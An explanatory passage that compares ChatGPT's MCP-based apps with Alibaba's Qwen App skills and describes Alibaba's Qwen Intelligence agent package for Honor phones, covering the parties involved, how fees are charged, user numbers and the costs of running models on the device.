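ChatGPT's apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to outside software. A company runs a server that lists the tools ChatGPT's model can call. The server can return data and also a small interactive page, such as a map of flats for sale, that appears in the conversation.

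Expedia's service in ChatGPT is closer to a Qwen skill than to a branded agent. Expedia controls the data and the appearance of its page, but ChatGPT handles the conversation, so Expedia doesn't have to pay for a language model.

Three parties have to agree: the company that builds the app, OpenAI, which reviews it before listing it, and the user, who connects it and sees what information it may receive. OpenAI opened submissions to outside developers in December 2025, two months after the first partners appeared. Alibaba also took about two months, from its June announcement to its self-service platform in August.

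When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase. Alibaba has not published even this much about how it charges the Qwen App's partners.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the apps launched. Qwen's 166 million is a monthly figure, which is easier to reach, so the real gap was wider than the difference between the two numbers. The services hardly compete for the same orders, however, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

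### Qwen Intelligence on Honor phones

In September 2026 Alibaba moved closer to ByteDance's approach. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) described a package for phone makers that ranges from models adapted for on-device use to finished agents. The package is meant to let a phone's assistant complete tasks that involve several apps. Honor adopted it first, and the first devices were to be the Magic9 series, due on 28 September, and the Honor Robot Phone.

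The two companies are adapting the models to understand images, respond quickly and use on-screen buttons and menus, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter*. The Doubao phone also uses on-screen controls this way. Fang Fei, who runs Honor's product line, said a model can't run complex agents by itself and needs a framework to coordinate perception, planning, tools and execution.

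Honor controls the operating system, so it can grant permissions that the Qwen App would not normally have. Steven Hoi, an Alibaba vice-president, said the company will not make phones. That should make other manufacturers more willing to use the package, though people in the industry told Yicai Global that phone makers also need to keep control of the user's experience and data.

Neither account explains whether an Honor phone can use the skills and agents that companies have connected to the Qwen App. If it can, a request for a KFC meal could go straight to KFC's skill, and the assistant would need to operate the screen only for companies that have not connected. Otherwise, Alibaba will have two separate systems for placing the same order, and the one on the phone may run into the same blocks that ByteDance did.

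Running part of the work on the phone could also lower Alibaba's costs. A small model on the device can interpret "a coffee nearby" without using Alibaba's data centres, which would help most with cheap orders, where commission barely covers the cost of handling the request. The model would use the phone's battery and memory, two of the limits that Fang said Honor and Alibaba were taking into account.
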